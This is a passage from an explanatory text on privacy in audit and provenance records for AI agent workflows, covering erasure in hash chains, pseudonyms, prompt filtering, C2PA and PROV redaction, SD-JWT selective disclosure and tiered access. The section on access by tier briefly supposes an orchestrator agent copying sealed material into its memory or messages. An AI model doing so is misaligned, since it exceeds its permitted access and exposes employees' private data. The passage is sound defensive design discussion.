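Employees have rights over these logs too. The AEPD notes that someone who wrote a prompt may be able to request access to it, so the company must be able to find Ana's prompts among everyone else's.

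Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* mentions an earlier, similar analysis by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. TrustArc's *Best Practices* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance from the French regulator CNIL, which asks organisations to be transparent about personal data and to divide responsibilities clearly.

### Deleting something from a log that can't change

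An append-only log makes erasure difficult. If the company puts Ana's whole prompt in a hash chain and later deletes the prompt, an auditor can no longer recompute that entry's hash. The company could rebuild the chain, but then the auditor would have to trust that the company had changed nothing else.

A better design keeps the content outside the chain. For each entry, the software first hashes the content together with a *salt*, a random string, and then puts only the result in the chain:

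*c*ᵢ = SHA-256(saltᵢ, contentᵢ)

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(metadataᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

While the company still has the content and the salt, an auditor can check that nobody has altered the prompt. When the storage period ends, the company deletes both. The auditor can still verify the chain because this requires only *c*ᵢ, but nobody can recover the prompt from that value. The auditor can see that Ana sent a prompt and when, but can't read it.

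The company has to plan for this before it writes the first entry. It also has to delete every backup, and it can't reach copies other people made. Git is especially awkward because its commits form a hash chain and anyone who copied the repository earlier still has the original.

### Monitoring workers and protecting contributors

A contribution record can easily become a record of how people work. The AEPD warns that an agent's memory and logs may amount to a profile of the employees who use it. Baumann and colleagues show that such profiling takes little effort. They had a language model read the transcripts, rate each session's success from 0 to 100 and assign its user a type, such as "expert nitpicker", "vague requester" or "mind changer". They did this to improve coding agents, but a manager with access to the company's transcripts could profile Ana and Ben the same way.

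The resulting profile could also be wrong. Ben's account approved the report at 21:55 on a Sunday, so he might look unusually diligent when his agent did the work. Ana's prompt might suggest she was working while on sick leave. Employees therefore have good reason to ask who can read the logs and for what purpose. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

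Contributors to public projects may want to hide their legal names, for example to avoid harassment or an employer's disapproval. Projects can often accommodate them. The Linux kernel refuses anonymous contributions and requires a "known identity" for a sign-off, but this doesn't have to be a legal name. A long-standing pseudonym gives maintainers someone to question and a reputation to judge, though it is less useful to a court trying to order someone to pay.

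Full transcripts can weaken a pseudonym because the way a contributor writes to coding agents and steers them might help a reader recognise that person under another name. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses recorded sessions to build simulated users that reproduce a particular person's habits, and warns that somebody could use such a simulator to imitate the real user without consent.

### Pseudonyms, roles and separate metadata

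The simplest protection is to replace a name with a role, such as "finance reviewer". This works in a large department but not in a small one. At Bashi AI, where one technical lead worked with two engineers, "technical lead" identified a single person.

A random pseudonym such as "contributor-7f3a" reveals less than a name, provided that the company stores the list linking pseudonyms to names separately. If Ben keeps the same pseudonym for years, an auditor can discover that one reviewer never checks figures against their source. But the record also becomes a profile of Ben, and a single mistake that links the pseudonym to his name reveals that the profile is his. Using a new pseudonym for each report prevents this, but also hides the pattern from the auditor.

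Keeping content separate from metadata works well for tracing the 4.2 million figure, because the file server's log leads to the table of sales targets without anyone reading a prompt. But only the text of the handovers would show whether the orchestrator had asked for that table. Metadata can also be private, since a file name such as "Ana sick note" reveals as much as the file.

The watermarks that Nian and colleagues tested also hide an agent's identity from ordinary readers, but they do nothing for Ana or Ben.

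### Filtering prompts before storing them

Software can try to remove private details before anything reaches the log, but searching for recognisable patterns isn't enough. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, planted markers and standard formats such as card numbers accounted for only 18% of the leaks that their detector had to find. Detecting the rest required understanding the meaning of the text. For example, a pattern search would miss "I'm on sick leave" because it contains no name or number.

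Stronger filters protect more information but make agents less effective. El Yagoubi and colleagues built one that blocked every sensitive field not on a list of permitted fields. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Gupta and colleagues tested a filter without such a list. It reduced the share of inappropriate details from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts the agent gathered fell from 97.0% to 77.9%. A company can avoid this loss by filtering only the copy that goes into the log and letting the agents work with the original.

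No single list of private topics will suit everyone. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test for leaks between users' agents. It takes its privacy labels from individual survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one simulated user and not for another. This is a reason to let people check their own prompts. In *SWE-WhatIf*'s user study, the researchers replaced identifying details on the participants' own computers and uploaded only the parts of each session they needed. Ana could do something similar on Monday, and the stored copy should then mark where she removed something.

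### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a staff number

Replacing a name in the record with a hash doesn't reliably hide who the person is if the hashed value is easy to guess. Suppose Ana's staff number is 0417 and the log contains SHA-256("0417"). Nobody can calculate the number from the hash, but there are only 10,000 four-digit numbers, so anyone can hash 0000, 0001 and so on until one matches. A laptop can try them all in well under a second.

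Adding a secret salt of 128 random bits prevents this. The log now contains SHA-256(salt, "0417"), so an attacker would have to try each staff number with each of 2¹²⁸ possible salts, or about 3.4 × 10⁴² combinations. The company can still confirm the number later by revealing the salt to an auditor.

The salt has to stay secret. Websites often store a password's salt beside its hash, which is acceptable because a good password is hard to guess even when the salt is known. But an attacker who could see the salt for a staff number would again need only 10,000 guesses. The same salt and number always give the same hash, so the company should also use a different salt for each record if it doesn't want outsiders to connect the records.

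An unsalted hash doesn't protect a field with few possible values. Somebody could work out the value behind a hash of "sick leave: yes" in at most two guesses. Cursor's format has a field for a passage's hash but none for a salt, so a company that published the trace of a confidential report would let outsiders test guesses about the report's shorter lines.

### Redacting manifests and graphs

C2PA lets a later manifest remove an assertion from an earlier one, as long as the later manifest lists what it removed. If an assertion in the manifest of Sunday's draft contained Ana's prompt, the company could redact that assertion when it made the PDF for the bank. The bank would see that an assertion was missing and what type it was. C2PA doesn't allow anyone to redact the list of actions, so the company couldn't use redaction to hide that AI generated the text.

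Redaction affects only the new file, so anyone who has Sunday's draft still has the prompt. The old claim also keeps the hash of the removed assertion, so someone could again test guesses at the prompt against it. C2PA lets software add a salt to make this harder. Leaving the prompt out of the manifest from the start would be safer.

PROV has no built-in redaction, but a company can publish a reduced copy of a graph. Removing the instruction from Ana's graph leaves the path from the report to the table of targets intact, but removing the "figures" entity would break that path, and the investigator's query would stop at the draft. The company should replace an entity like this with a neutral placeholder that keeps its links. PROV-AGENT makes prompts fairly easy to withhold because each one is a separate entity.

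Signatures complicate this. If an attestation covers the hash of the whole graph, the reduced copy won't match it, so the company has to sign that copy as well. The bank then has to trust that the company removed only private details.

### Showing part of a signed record

*Selective disclosure* avoids the need for a second signature. In SD-JWT, an internet standard for such records, the issuer signs a list of salted hashes instead of the fields themselves. A record of Ben's review might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

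```
Signed by the company:
  hashes: [7be1, c40d, 19fa]

Held separately:
  7be1: (salt), "reviewer", "Ben"
  c40d: (salt), "staff_number", "0582"
  19fa: (salt), "compared_with_source", "no"
```

To show the bank only the last field, the company sends the signed list and the last line. The bank hashes that line, finds the result, 19fa, in the list and checks the signature. It learns nothing about the other two fields, because their salts remain secret.

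Whoever holds the fields chooses which to show, so Ben could prove that he was the reviewer but withhold the line showing that nobody compared the figures. The issuer can prevent this by keeping that line permanently visible in the signed part. Two recipients could also recognise the same record by its signature and combine the fields each had seen.

### Access by tier

A company can give different people access to different parts of the record. Every reader sees the label, and colleagues who work on the report can open the internal record. The most sensitive material goes into *sealed evidence*, an encrypted copy that two people, such as the data protection officer and a staff representative, must agree to open, and the system logs each opening.

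Access rules fail if the links bypass them, as many chatbot users discovered. They also fail if Ana's orchestrator can open everything she can, because it might copy sealed material into its memory or its next message. Agents should therefore have no access to sealed material.

### Recording more or recording less

People who want fuller records can point out that nobody knows in advance which details will matter, and that a company can restrict or delete a record later but can't recreate one it never kept. If Ana had asked for "actual revenue, not targets" and the orchestrator had dropped those words, her original prompt would be the best evidence that she gave the right instruction. If the company had stored only metadata, it might blame her, and she couldn't prove that she had asked for actual revenue.

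However, any stored detail can leak, and a manager could later use a log kept to trace one error to rank employees. Language models have made it easy to search thousands of transcripts for this purpose. People who expect such scrutiny may write less openly or move their work to private accounts, which would make the record less complete. Some kernel contributors similarly kept quiet about AI because they feared a backlash.

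The case for recording more is strong for instructions, sources and decisions, but weak for personal circumstances. Ana's exact request could clear her of blame, but her illness adds little once the record shows when she received the draft. The table therefore covers the work in detail and includes little about the people. The company would delete the sealed material after a fixed period, unless it had to keep it longer because of a dispute or a legal duty.

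| Field | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI generated the text | Public label | Readers need it to judge the report |
| Ana as responsible person | Public label | Colleagues need someone to ask; the bank's copy can name only the company |
| Whether anyone compared the figures with their source | Public label | It warns readers about unchecked numbers |
| Each agent's name, model and version | Internal record | It helps to find other reports with the same fault |
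| The table the research subagent opened | Internal record | It reveals the source of the 4.2 million |
| The orchestrator's instructions to subagents, after filtering | Internal record | They show whether it asked for the wrong table |
| When the draft reached Ana, and the deadline | Internal record | They show whether she had time to check it |
| Whether Ben or his agent decided to approve | Internal record, under a pseudonym | An auditor needs the decision but not always the name |
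| The list linking pseudonyms to names | Sealed evidence | A court or a serious investigation may need it |
| Ana's original prompt, without the health remark | Sealed evidence | It could prove what she asked for |
| Full transcripts, after filtering | Sealed evidence | They may settle a dispute, but filters miss some private details |
| Ana's sick leave | Not recorded | Human resources already has it |
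| The contents of any payroll file an agent opened | Not recorded | The file's name and the time are enough to investigate the access |
| When Ana and Ben were active at their computers | Not recorded | It would monitor them without explaining the error |
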